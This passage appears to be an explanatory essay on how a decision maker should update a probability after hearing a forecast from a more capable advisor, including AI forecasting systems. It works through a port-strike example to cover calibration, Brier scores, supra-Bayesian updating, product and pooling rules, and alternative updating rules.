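# How to Update on Forecasts from an Advisor More Capable Than Oneself

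## What does it mean to consult a better forecaster?

A probability forecast is a number that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks a future event is. People making decisions often ask for a forecast from someone who predicts better than they do. A patient asks a surgeon about the chance of recovery, a farmer looks up the chance of rain, and some people now ask AI systems. Most of them already have an opinion when they ask. Probability theory and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief, address how they should change that opinion after hearing the forecast. The *principal* is the person who must form a belief and decide, and the *advisor* is the person or system that supplies the forecast.

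An importer's goods all come through one port, where the dockworkers are in a pay dispute. The importer, who follows the dispute in the newspapers, thinks there is a 20% chance that a strike will close the port for at least one full day before the end of March. The advisor, which has a better record than the importer on such questions, puts the chance at 70%. Sending the spring cargo by another route would cost $40,000, while a closure would cost $100,000 if the cargo were still headed for the port. Rerouting therefore has the lower expected cost if the probability of a closure is above 40%, so the importer would reroute if they used the advisor's forecast but not if they used their own.

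The importer should presumably move towards the better forecaster, but it is much less clear how far. Moving all the way to 70% would discard anything the importer knows about this port that the advisor may not. Stopping halfway, at 45%, would give the worse forecaster as much weight as the better one. The right answer may not even lie between the two numbers. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage and then learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently arrived at 96%. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though a competent second opinion supports the same dosage. Under the rule the paper defends, both doctors should move to about 99.8%.

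Intuition is a poor guide here and probably makes people update too little. In the experiments reported in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), people responded less to information that others had gathered than to information they had gathered themselves. This held even when participants had watched the others' draws from an urn, so distrust is unlikely to explain it. The importer's reluctance to move from 20% is therefore not evidence that 20% is a good estimate.

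### Credence, odds and evidence

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Betting is one way to give the number a meaning. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a simple principle: someone with a credence of 0.2 in an event should find it acceptable to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Credences must also be consistent with each other, so if the importer gives the port a 20% chance of closing, she must give it an 80% chance of staying open.

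Bayesians hold that credences should also change in a particular way when evidence comes in. Suppose the importer learns that the union has called a strike ballot. Suppose too that out of 100 disputes like this one, 20 end in a closure, and that the union calls a ballot in 12 of those 20 and in 12 of the other 80. The importer can rule out the disputes without a ballot. Half of the remaining 24 end in a closure, so the importer's credence should rise from 20% to 50%. This is called *conditioning*, which means striking out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the rest.

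The same calculation is quicker in odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the event happens than if it does not. Here the ballot has a probability of 60% given a closure (12 in 20) and 15% otherwise (12 in 80), a ratio of 4. Bayes' theorem then takes a very short form:

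new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The importer's odds go from 1/4 to 1, which is 50% again. Many authors take natural logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence raises or lowers the *log-odds* by a fixed amount. A credence of 20% has log-odds of about −1.39, and the ballot adds 1.39, which gives log-odds of zero, or an even chance.

### Calibration and skill

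Calling the advisor "better" presupposes some way to grade probabilities, which requires many forecasts because a single event reveals little about their accuracy. If the port closes, the advisor's 70% will look more accurate than the importer's 20%, but a closure is consistent with both.

The best-known standard is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability x happen a fraction x of the time. For example, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that calibrated forecasts reveal how many of a set of events will occur, but not which ones. He proves that someone whose forecasts are calibrated on every group of cases with the same stakes can work out in advance how well a policy will do in total. An importer facing a hundred disputes with the same sums at risk could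 use such forecasts to budget.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe one who states the long-run frequency of rain every day, and call this person "well-calibrated but clearly useless". Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 50% every day, while another says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. As Foster and Hart recall, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

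The *Brier score* distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% misses by 0.5 each day and scores 0.25, while the one who is certain and right scores 0. Foster and Hart write the score as the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability is from how often it rained on the days with that forecast. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast, and knowledge of the weather lowers it. The table gives both parts for four forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days.

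| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20%, equally often, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Says 75% before every wet day, 25% before every dry one | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 100% before every wet day, 0% before every dry one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 75%/25% forecaster, whom Foster and Hart also consider, is badly calibrated but still far more useful than either of the two above. Anyone who noticed the pattern could read "75%" as "certain" and have a perfect forecast. The same method can correct forecasts that are too high. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a listener with access to the record can read "70%" as 40%.

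The meteorologist Brier designed the score so that forecasters could not game it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing schemes tempted them to state something other than what they expected. Under his scheme, a forecaster with credence p who announces x has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (x − p)². This is lowest when x equals p, so forecasters who care only about their score do best by announcing their actual credence. Brier's original version counted rain and no rain separately and ran from 0 to 2. Converted to the scale used above, his sample of ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.095, while a forecaster who gave the true frequency of 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

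Even if the advisor is calibrated, the importer should not simply believe 70%, because calibration describes an average over many cases and the principal's own evidence may show that the present case is unusual. DeGroot and Fienberg describe calibrated forecasts as ones that can be taken at face value, which seems right for a listener who knows nothing else. But suppose the advisor gave 70% to 100 events, and exactly 70 of them happened. Suppose also that the importer had given 20% to ten of these events, and that only four of the ten happened, while 66 of the other 90 did. The advisor is perfectly calibrated across the 100 events, yet the events on which the two disagree this sharply happened only 40% of the time.

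### Ways of being better

Two advisors may have the same Brier score because of different strengths. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. A sensible forecaster who sees neither toss says 25% every round, for a Brier score of about 0.19. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and improves to about 0.13. That gain comes entirely from *information*. Someone who sees neither toss and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% every round and does slightly worse than the sensible forecaster, at 0.20. This is *bias*, an error that always runs in the same direction. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 0% or 50% accordingly.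 These forecasts average the correct 25%, but they vary independently of the outcome. The paper calls this variation *noise*, and it worsens the score to 0.25.

In the port dispute, an advisor with more information might have read the port authority's filings and the union's accounts. A less biased advisor would not share, for example, the importer's habit of rating every strike threat too low because none has yet hurt the business. Better reasoning is harder to isolate. Both parties may have the same facts, and the advisor may do more with them. The advisor might work out that the port will close only if mediation fails, a notice period runs out and a court refuses an injunction, and then estimate the probability of each step, while the importer relies on a general impression. In the terms of the coin game, good reasoning shows up partly as less noise and partly as information that a poorer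 reasoner had but failed to use.

In four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, training in probabilistic reasoning, teamwork, and the selection of talented forecasters all made forecasts more accurate. When Satopää and colleagues applied their model to the tournaments, they found that all three improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, rather than by adding information. This was true even of the training, which was meant to remove bias.

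How the importer should respond depends on the source of the advisor's advantage. If the principal differs from the advisor only by a known bias, the principal can correct their own number and doesn't need advice. If the advisor has more information, the principal may still know a fact the advisor lacks, such as a foreman's remark that never reached the newspapers. If the advisor reasons better, the principal's 20% may reflect a mistake rather than any extra fact.

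### What the principal cannot check

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through lengthy research with prompts, tools and helper agents. The user enters a precisely worded question and gets a probability with reasons and sources. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a benchmark on which the best of these systems now score about level with "superforecasters", the people with the strongest forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked such a system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in fees, it gave a probability of 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources.

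Few people will read 212 sources to check an answer that took five minutes to produce. If they did, they could condition on the evidence directly and would need the forecast much less. Most users have to rely on the 7% in place of everything that went into it.

Evaluating the system's reasoning is a separate difficulty. The four reasons in Alexander's example are easy to follow: hundreds of viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable is tight, people may not bother with preventive sprays, and nobody measures the rate of colds well. All four support a low number, but it is hard to see why they support 7% rather than 3% or 15%. A reader who finds them persuasive has learned little about whether the system weighed them well. Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. Alexander put the question to a second AI system, which gave 8.8%,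 and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%, rather than try to audit the argument.

Sometimes a forecaster's evidence can't be separated from their reasoning. Easwaran et al. mention chicken-sexers, who reportedly learn to tell the sex of chicks without being able to explain how. Two of them might look at the same chick and be 70% and 90% confident that it is male. For all they know, they are responding to different cues, and it is doubtful whether anyone could say how much of either person's confidence comes from what they saw and how much from how they interpreted it.

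The motives behind a forecast raise a different doubt, one that greater competence does not remove. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy about accurate forecasts from systems controlled by very powerful companies. If the firm behind the importer's advisor also sold space on the alternative shipping route, the importer could not tell from the 70% figure alone whether it was an honest forecast or a sales pitch.

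### Conditioning or pooling

The importer has two main ways to combine their 20% with the advisor's 70% into a single credence. The first is to condition on the forecast, which means treating it as evidence, like the strike ballot, and applying Bayes' theorem. The importer has to judge how much more likely the advisor was to say 70% if the port is going to close than if it is not. To end up at 70%, they need this likelihood ratio to be about 9.3, since the odds must rise from 1/4 to 7/3. A ratio of 4 would leave them at 50%. Easwaran and colleagues regard conditioning as the correct method for anyone who has the credences it requires, but they concede that this requirement is unrealistic, because a principal would need opinions in advance about every number that any advisor might announce.

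The alternative is an *opinion pool*, a fixed formula that turns several probabilities into one. A plain average gives 45%, and an average that counts the advisor three times as heavily gives 57.5%. The importer needs only the two numbers and a choice of weights. But much of the work on such formulas aims to find one number that represents the opinion of a group, such as a committee deciding whether to approve an investment, whether or not any member ought to change their mind. Easwaran and his co-authors carefully separate this task from updating. A formula that suits a committee may not suit an importer who wants to learn from a better forecaster. For a Bayesian, it suits the importer only if its result matches what conditioning on the forecast would give, under likelihood ratios that the importer could reasonably accept.

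## How does a Bayesian treat someone else's probability as evidence?

In *supra-Bayesian updating*, you condition on another party's stated probability, just as the importer conditioned on the strike ballot.

Let A be the event that the port closes, p the importer's credence before the report, and q the number the advisor reports. Let f(q | A) be the probability that the advisor reports q if the port closes, and f(q | not A) the probability that it reports q otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the new credence in A is p × f(q | A) divided by the overall probability of the report. The new credence in "not A" is (1 − p) × f(q | not A) divided by the same quantity. Taking the ratio removes the common divisor:

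new odds = p/(1 − p) × f(q | A)/f(q | not A)

This update works even if q is a poor probability, or not a probability at all. An advisor that answered in colours would be just as useful if the importer knew how often it answered "green" before a closure and how often it answered "green" when no closure followed.

Suppose the importer has a record of 1,000 similar disputes, of which 200 closed a port. The advisor gave a 70% chance of closure in 100 of the 1,000, and 70 of those 100 ended in a closure. The advisor therefore said 70% in 35% of the disputes that closed a port (70 of 200) and in 3.75% of those that didn't (30 of 800). The likelihood ratio is about 9.3, which raises the importer's probability from 20% to 70%.

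This assumes that the importer's 20% is just the base rate in the record. If it also reflects facts about this port, both likelihoods must account for them. The importer then needs to know how often the advisor says 70% before closures in disputes that looked to the importer just as this one does. Few records contain that information, which causes most of the method's problems.

The method developed over about a decade. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered a decision maker who knows little about some quantity and must combine several experts' opinions into a single input for a Bayesian analysis. He compared mathematical formulas with feedback and group discussion as ways to do this. In Morris (1974), *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, the decision maker first describes what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' theorem to update on the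 expert's opinion. Morris presented this as the first theory of the problem wholly consistent with a subjectivist view of probability.

### Multiplying the two opinions

Morris then proved a simple rule in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977). A decision maker who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's probability curve by their own and normalise the result (rescale it so that the total probability is 1).

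Suppose both parties assume there will be a closure but disagree about its length. The importer's opinion is a bell curve centred on 10 days with a standard deviation of 4, and the advisor's is centred on 16 days with a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying the heights of the two curves at every length gives another bell curve, centred on 14.8 days with a standard deviation of about 1.8. It lies closer to the advisor's curve because the advisor's estimate was more precise, and it is narrower than either original.

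The same operation works on a yes-or-no question. The importer multiplies the two probabilities of a closure, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the two probabilities of no closure, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Rescaling gives 0.14/0.38, or 37%. In odds, the importer has multiplied their own 1/4 by the advisor's 7/3, using the advisor's odds as the likelihood ratio instead of the 9.3 from the record.

The importer can use the advisor's odds as a likelihood ratio only if two conditions hold. First, the advisor must have started from even odds, so that its 7/3 comes entirely from evidence. Second, its evidence must be independent of the importer's given the outcome. This means that if we knew whether the port would close, the importer's findings would give no further clue to the advisor's. If the importer accepts both conditions, their probability of closure becomes 37%, and they should leave the cargo on its present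 route, since rerouting pays only above 40%.

### Why the answer can be 84%

Even odds are a strange starting point for an event as unusual as a port closure. Suppose instead that both parties initially knew that one dispute in ten closes a port. The importer then read the local newspapers and raised its probability from 10% to 20%, while the advisor read other material and raised its probability from 10% to 70%. The advisor's evidence multiplied its odds by 21, from 1/9 to 7/3. If this evidence is independent of the importer's in the sense just described, the importer can multiply its own odds by the same factor, from 1/4 to 21/4, which gives a probability of 84%.

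Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, give the general formula. With a shared starting probability s, the combined probability is

(1 − s)pq / [(1 − s)pq + s(1 − p)(1 − q)]

For the importer, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 and the other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024, so the result is 0.126/0.150 = 84%. When s is 50%, the factors s and 1 − s cancel and the formula reduces to the product rule.

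The importer's 20% is evidence for a closure because it is higher than the 10% starting point. The importer found evidence that multiplied the odds by 2.25, and the advisor found different evidence that multiplied them by 21. Somebody who has both pieces of evidence should be more confident than somebody who has only one, so the combined answer is higher than both opinions. The two doctors with the drug dosage end up above both of their opinions for the same reason.

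The table applies the formula to other starting points. The importer is at 20% and the advisor at 70% in every row.

| Shared starting point | Importer's evidence multiplies the odds by | Advisor's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 44.3 | 92% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 21 | 84% |
| 20% | 1 | 9.3 | 70% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.3 | 37% |
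| 80% | 0.06 | 0.58 | 13% |

In the bottom row, both parties started at 80% and lowered their estimates, so the advisor's 70% is a reason for the importer to go lower. The choice of route changes when the starting point passes about 47%. The two stated numbers therefore don't determine which direction the importer's estimate should move or which route to choose.

### An advisor who already has the principal's evidence

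The calculation changes again if the advisor has read the local newspapers too. Dawid and his co-authors define an expert as someone who shares the principal's view of the world but knows more. They assume that the two once had the same information and the same credences, and that only the advisor has learned anything since. They show that the principal should then adopt the advisor's probability. If the advisor says 70%, the importer can't tell which evidence led to that number, but would also be at 70% after seeing it, whatever it was. The importer's probability after hearing only the number is an average over those possible bodies of evidence, so it is 70% as well.

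Someone who adopts the advisor's probability is still using their own evidence, because the advisor has already counted it. Multiplying it in again would count it twice. The argument for adopting the probability fails if the person has even one fact that the advisor lacks. In that case, Dawid and colleagues recommend that the person treat themselves as one more expert and combine the two opinions, starting from the credence that both held before their information diverged.

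A principal can sometimes choose which of these situations to be in. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, observes that one way to be certain that an expert has all of one's information is to hand it over. With a human consultant that may take hours. With an AI system, the importer can paste in the newspaper reports and the foreman's remark before asking the question, and then has a better case for 70% than for 37% or 84%. DeGroot also requires that the expert process the information as the principal would with the proper training, which an advisor that misreads the foreman's remark does not do.

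DeGroot also constructs an example that should discourage anyone from combining forecasts by feel. Two forecasters always say either 25% or 75%. In 16 typical cases, both say 75% nine times, both say 25% once, and they differ six times. The event happens every time they agree and never when they differ. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in 9 of the 12 cases where either one says 75% and in 1 of the 4 where either one says 25%. Yet anyone who hears both forecasts can predict with certainty whether the event will happen, and two forecasts of 25% mean that it will. The example is artificial, but it shows that knowing each forecaster's complete record separately is not enough to combine their forecasts, because one also has to know how often the event happens for each pair of forecasts.

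### The objections of 1986

In 1983 Morris tried to derive the product rule from axioms, general conditions that any reasonable method of combining opinions ought to meet. If he had succeeded, a principal could have used the rule without assessing any likelihoods. The journal *Management Science* later published four papers criticizing the attempt. Winkler's introduction to them, *Expert Resolution* (1986), compared the axiomatic approach with modelling the expert.

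*Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments* (Schervish, 1986) argues that the axioms contradict each other. *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (Lindley, 1986) rejects one of them because it makes the results for discrete and continuous quantities conflict, which they don't in a coherent approach.

The product rule's result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose the importer splits the closure into "first in February" and "first in March". Their own credences are 10% and 10%, with 80% for no closure, and the advisor's are 35%, 35% and 30%. The products are 0.035, 0.035 and 0.24, which rescale to a total of 23% for a closure. With a single category for closures, the result was 37%, although neither party has learned anything new. The rule treats all listed outcomes as equally likely to begin with, so the split raised the starting probability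 of a closure from one half to two thirds.

Clemen's objection in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) matters most for someone with a single advisor. The product rule doesn't let the decision maker express a belief that their own opinion and the expert's are dependent. Clemen traced this problem to the calibration step. The decision maker has to calibrate the expert's statement before multiplying, and doing this properly involves the likelihoods that Morris had hoped to avoid.

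Dawid and his colleagues analyse a model in which each party sees one noisy measurement, which tends to be higher if the event is going to happen. The errors in the two measurements may be correlated. Suppose that both parties start at 10% and that the advisor's measurement separates the two outcomes twice as well as the importer's. As before, the importer's opinion is 20% and the advisor's is 70%. If the errors are uncorrelated, the importer should go to 84%. With a correlation of 0.25 the answer is 75%, and with 0.5 it is 70%, since the importer's measurement is then just a noisier version of the advisor's and adds nothing to it. At 0.75 the answer rises to 77%, because the two measurements share so much error that the importer can use their own to estimate and remove some of the error in the advisor's. An importer who thinks "we probably read some of the same things" can't tell from that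 alone how far the correct answer is from 84%.

The fourth critic, French, asked whether it matters to a decision maker that an expert is well calibrated. In *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986), he suggested that calibration cannot be usefully defined without reference to the decision maker. The port example supports this. DeGroot reports a usage in which an expert is well calibrated if the listener would adopt the expert's probability unchanged, which here would be 70%. Morris's theorem also concerns a calibrated expert, but the corresponding rule gives 37%. Whether the advisor is calibrated *for the importer* depends on what the importer already knows and whether the advisor has taken it into account.

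Morris ended the exchange with a reply, *Observations on Expert Aggregation* (1986). The product rule remains correct under its assumptions and is still useful as a quick calculation for two people who started from even odds and did their research separately. But the critics were right that it does not replace thinking about how the expert's opinion relates to one's own.

### Modelling a mind abler than one's own

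Given Clemen's objection, the principal has to go back to the likelihoods, which are hard to estimate for a very capable advisor. To estimate f(70% | closure) from scratch, the importer would have to imagine what evidence the advisor would find before a closure and what it would conclude from it, and an importer who could do that well would have little need for the advisor.

Where there is a long record of similar questions, as with the 1,000 disputes above, the importer needs to know only how the advisor's reports go with outcomes, just as people rely on thermometers without understanding how they work. This approach works much less well for unusual reports, which are often the most valuable, because a less capable person's model of a more capable advisor fails most badly where the advisor sees something that the person does not. *Learning from a Black Box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2022) gives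 the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Many observers thought the move strange and probably a mistake, and later celebrated it. If they had tried to apply the supra-Bayesian formula at the time, they would have discounted the move, because they would have judged it more probable from a malfunctioning program than from a strong one.

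Ke and colleagues look for a different rule because the decision maker lacks the joint prior that Bayes' theorem requires, namely credences about every combination of outcome and recommendation. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, add that even with a joint prior, Bayes' theorem alone gives very little guidance. They prove that almost any way of responding to reports is consistent with the theorem under some choice of likelihoods. The rule must respond in the right direction when the decision maker learns that an event has definitely occurred, but it has few other conditions to meet.

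Suppose the importer plans to move to 84% on hearing a high number and to about 13% on hearing a low one. This is coherent if they give a high number a 10% chance, because the average of the two planned credences, weighted 10 to 90, is the 20% they hold now. The plan implies that a high number has a 42% chance if a closure is coming and a 2% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 21. An importer who planned to move only to 37% could justify that plan in a similar way. The one firm constraint is that the planned credences, weighted by the chance of each number, must average to the present one. An importer who intends to adopt the advisor's forecast, and expects it to be around 60%, therefore cannot coherently be at 20% now.

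### Getting by with less than a full model

A principal can often act without fully specifying the likelihoods. The importer should reroute if their credence passes 40%, which corresponds to odds of 2/3. Starting from odds of 1/4, they need a likelihood ratio of at least 8/3, or about 2.7. This means the advisor must be at least 2.7 times as likely to say 70% when a closure is coming as when it is not. The importer may be confident of that without knowing whether the ratio is 5 or 20. Dawid and his colleagues' argument for adopting the 70% also doesn't require explicit likelihoods. The importer only needs to believe that the advisor shares their starting opinions and has all of their evidence.

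Another response is to spread one's credence over several models of the advisor. Suppose the importer gives equal credence to two hypotheses: the advisor is as good as the record of 1,000 disputes would suggest, or its forecasts are unrelated to what happens. A skilled advisor would forecast 70% before 35% of closures and in 3.75% of other disputes, which comes to 10% of all disputes. If a worthless advisor would forecast 70% in only 5% of disputes, the forecast is evidence of skill, and the importer's credence that the advisor is skilled rises from a half to two thirds. The probability of a closure is then two thirds of 70% plus one third of 20%, or 53%, and the importer reroutes. But if a worthless advisor would forecast 70% in 20% of disputes, the same forecast lowers the credence in its skill to one third, and the probability of a closure is 37%.

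This is better than picking one model and trusting it, but the result depends heavily on how a bad advisor would behave, which most people haven't thought about. The approach also shows why a startling forecast can be a legitimate reason to trust an advisor somewhat less, and why doing so is dangerous if the advisor is much better than the listener.

### Rules for an unknown process

Ke et al., like Dominiak et al., drop the likelihoods. They assume that the principal understands a report's content but doesn't know what produced it.

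Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid study a rule called *inertial updating*, under which the principal treats a report as a restriction on what they may believe and moves to the nearest belief that satisfies it. An importer who puts the chance of a closure at 20% and hears that it is between 60% and 70% moves to 60%. One who was already at 65% stays there. If the report is a single number, such as 70%, the importer adopts it. Dominiak et al. call this condition Compliance and compare it to a patient accepting a doctor's precise figures. The rest of the importer's opinions should shift as little as possible. Suppose the original 20% consisted of 5% for a closure in February and 15% for one in March. Under the distance measures that Dominiak et al. class as Bayesian, a report of 70% would move these to 17.5% and 52.5%, keeping the ratio of 1 to 3.

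Full acceptance suits a source one trusts completely. For other sources, Dominiak and colleagues offer a weighted version, in which the principal's new belief falls between the old belief and the one that inertial updating would give. People seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found that the weighted version predicted responses to AI recommendations better than a quasi-Bayesian model did.

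The *contraction rule* of Ke, Wu and Zhao applies to advisors that recommend an action. If an advisor that shares the importer's interests recommends rerouting, it evidently puts the chance of a closure above 40%, but the importer doesn't learn how far above. The importer picks one probability in that range to represent the recommendation, such as 70%, and moves a fraction of the way towards it, with a larger fraction for a more trusted advisor. If the fraction is one half, an importer who starts at 20% moves to 45%.

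The rule follows from two conditions on how people should learn from such advice, for problems with at least three possible states of the world. The first is that if one principal is less confident than another that some action beats an alternative, this should still be true after both hear the same recommendation. The second is that a principal who hears the same recommendation repeatedly, from independent sources of equal quality, should eventually come to agree with it.

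Bayesians can violate the requirement of eventual agreement. Suppose the options are a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain payment of 0.6. The certain payment is the best choice for anyone whose credence in the event is between 40% and 60%. Suppose also that one independent advisor after another recommends it. A Bayesian who finds the recommendation at all informative multiplies the odds by the same ratio each time, and eventually becomes so certain that the event will or won't happen that they no longer want the certain payment. Under the contraction rule, their credence would settle between 40% and 60%. Ke and colleagues think this is more reasonable for someone who isn't confident in their model of the advisors. A Bayesian might answer that such a person would have started to doubt the advisors' independence long before then, so the problem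 is the model, not Bayes' theorem.

In its published version, *Learning from a black box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2024) acknowledges a more serious defect in the contraction rule, showing that it can produce recency bias and lasting disagreement. Suppose the importer starts at 20%, treats a recommendation to reroute as 70% and the opposite recommendation as 10%, and moves halfway toward each figure. If they hear "reroute" first, they go up to 45% and then down to 27.5%. If they hear it second, they go down to 15% and then up to 42.5%. The importer reroutes only in the second case, although the advice is the same. Bayesian updating on two independent reports gives the same result in either order.

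Neither rule tells the principal how much to trust the source, which is the hardest part of deciding what to believe. An importer who hears 70% also can't reach 84% by inertial updating, with or without weights, because the result always lies between the old belief and the report. A principal with good independent evidence would therefore fail to use some of it. These rules are most attractive when the principal has no idea what the forecast is based on. A principal who knows that the advisor has read the same newspapers should use that knowledge.

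### Misjudging how the forecast came about

Principals who do adopt a model of their advisor risk adopting a wrong one. Suppose the importer and the advisor both started at even odds. The importer should then be at 37%, and keeping the original route has an expected cost of about $37,000. An importer who mistakenly thinks they both started at 10% goes to 84% and spends $40,000 on rerouting. That importer would have done better not to consult the advisor, since at 20% they would have kept the original route.

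*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a richer version of this mistake. In its main example, a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy sees a program's prediction of how long the patient will survive. The program learned from 1,000 earlier patients who had received treatment, but it doesn't take the dose into account. If the program predicts two months and the earlier patients had hardly any treatment, a strong dose may help, but if they had the strongest available, it would probably just add to the patient's suffering.

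The simulated doctor is a perfect Bayesian who uses the prediction to revise their beliefs about how well the drug works, then gives 20 units instead of 10 if they expect the higher dose to add more than five months. The researchers changed one of the doctor's prior beliefs at a time and compared patients' outcomes with and without the prediction. When the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, the prediction corrected the error and patients did better. When the doctor was wrong about the doses earlier patients had received, some simulated patients did worse than they would have without the prediction.

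A simplified calculation with the researchers' settings shows how this happens. Suppose the program predicts 16 months for a typical patient, who would live for 4 months without the drug. Earlier patients like this one had received about 12 units, so each unit adds one month, and the higher dose, which is ten units more, would add ten months. A doctor who believes they had received 24 units divides the same 12 extra months by 24 and concludes that the higher dose would add only five. That isn't enough to justify the higher dose, so the patient loses ten months of life, even though the prediction and the doctor's reasoning from it are both sound. Believing the earlier dose was twice its true size is a large error, and the full simulation also includes the doctor's uncertainty.

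The simulations used invented data, simple linear relationships and a single round of learning, so they don't show how often real decision makers have this problem. They do show that neither a sound prediction nor flawless updating is enough to prevent it. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that making the user more rational would not help, and recommend full documentation and proper training for users. The importer could likewise ask the advisor which sources it has read and what closure rate it started from. The answers would help them choose between 37%, 70% and 84% in a way that more careful arithmetic could not.

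## When is averaging the two opinions defensible?

An average of 20% and 70% takes a few seconds to work out and needs no model of the advisor. The usual formula is the *linear pool*. If w is the weight on the advisor, a number between 0 and 1, the pooled probability is

(1 − w)p + wq

which is 45% when the two opinions count equally. The *geometric pool* multiplies the opinions instead of adding them. It raises each party's probability for an outcome to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to 1. With equal weights the powers are square roots. A closure gets √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.374 and no closure gets √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.490, which rescale to 43% and 57%. On a yes-or-no question this is the same as averaging the log-odds.

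The two formulas nearly agree here, but they differ widely when one forecaster is close to certain. If the advisor had said 99.9%, the linear pool would give 60% and the geometric pool 94%. At the actual forecast of 70%, the importer should reroute if the advisor's weight is above 40% under the linear pool or 44% under the geometric pool. An importer who accepts that the better forecaster deserves at least half the weight would therefore reroute under either formula.

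### Four conditions on a pooling rule

Theorists often choose between pooling rules by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and proving which rules meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the main results. Here P₁ denotes the importer's probabilities over all possible outcomes, P₂ the advisor's, and F(P₁, P₂) the pooled ones.

*Unanimity* requires that if the parties give the same probability to every event, the pooled probabilities are the same as theirs, so F(P, P) = P. *Event-by-event pooling* requires the pooled probability of an event A to depend only on the probabilities the parties give to A. In symbols, F(P₁, P₂)(A) = D(P₁(A), P₂(A)), where the function D may differ from event to event.

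The linear pool meets both conditions, but the geometric pool meets only the first. Suppose the importer's 20% consists of 5% for a first closure in February and 15% for one in March, while the advisor's 70% consists of 60% for February and 10% for March. The geometric pool gives a 43% probability of closure when the only outcomes are closure and no closure, but 38% when closure is split by month. The importer would then no longer reroute, although neither the importer nor the advisor has changed their probability of a closure. The linear pool gives 45% either way.

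Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that with at least three possible outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that meet both conditions. The reason is roughly that the pooled probability of "February or March" must equal the pooled probability of February plus that of March, whatever numbers the parties supply. A rule that pools each event separately can guarantee this only if it is additive, and taking square roots, as the geometric pool does, is not additive. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, where the geometric pool also meets both conditions.

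Each party's weight must also be the same for every event, because otherwise the pooled probabilities might not sum to 100%. If the importer gave the advisor three quarters of the weight on February and half on everything else, the three pooled probabilities would sum to 114%. This requirement is awkward for anyone who trusts the advisor more on some matters than on others.

Madansky proposed a third condition in 1964, *external Bayesianity*, which concerns evidence that both parties receive. Suppose they learn that a court has refused to block the strike, and that this is three times as probable if a closure is coming as if it is not. An importer who averages first is at 45%, and the news takes them to 71%. If instead each party updates first, the importer goes to 43% and the advisor to 87.5%, and the average is 65%. Madansky's condition rules out this dependence on the order. Writing P*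 for the opinion P after an update on the evidence, it requires

F(P₁*, P₂*) = F(P₁, P₂)*

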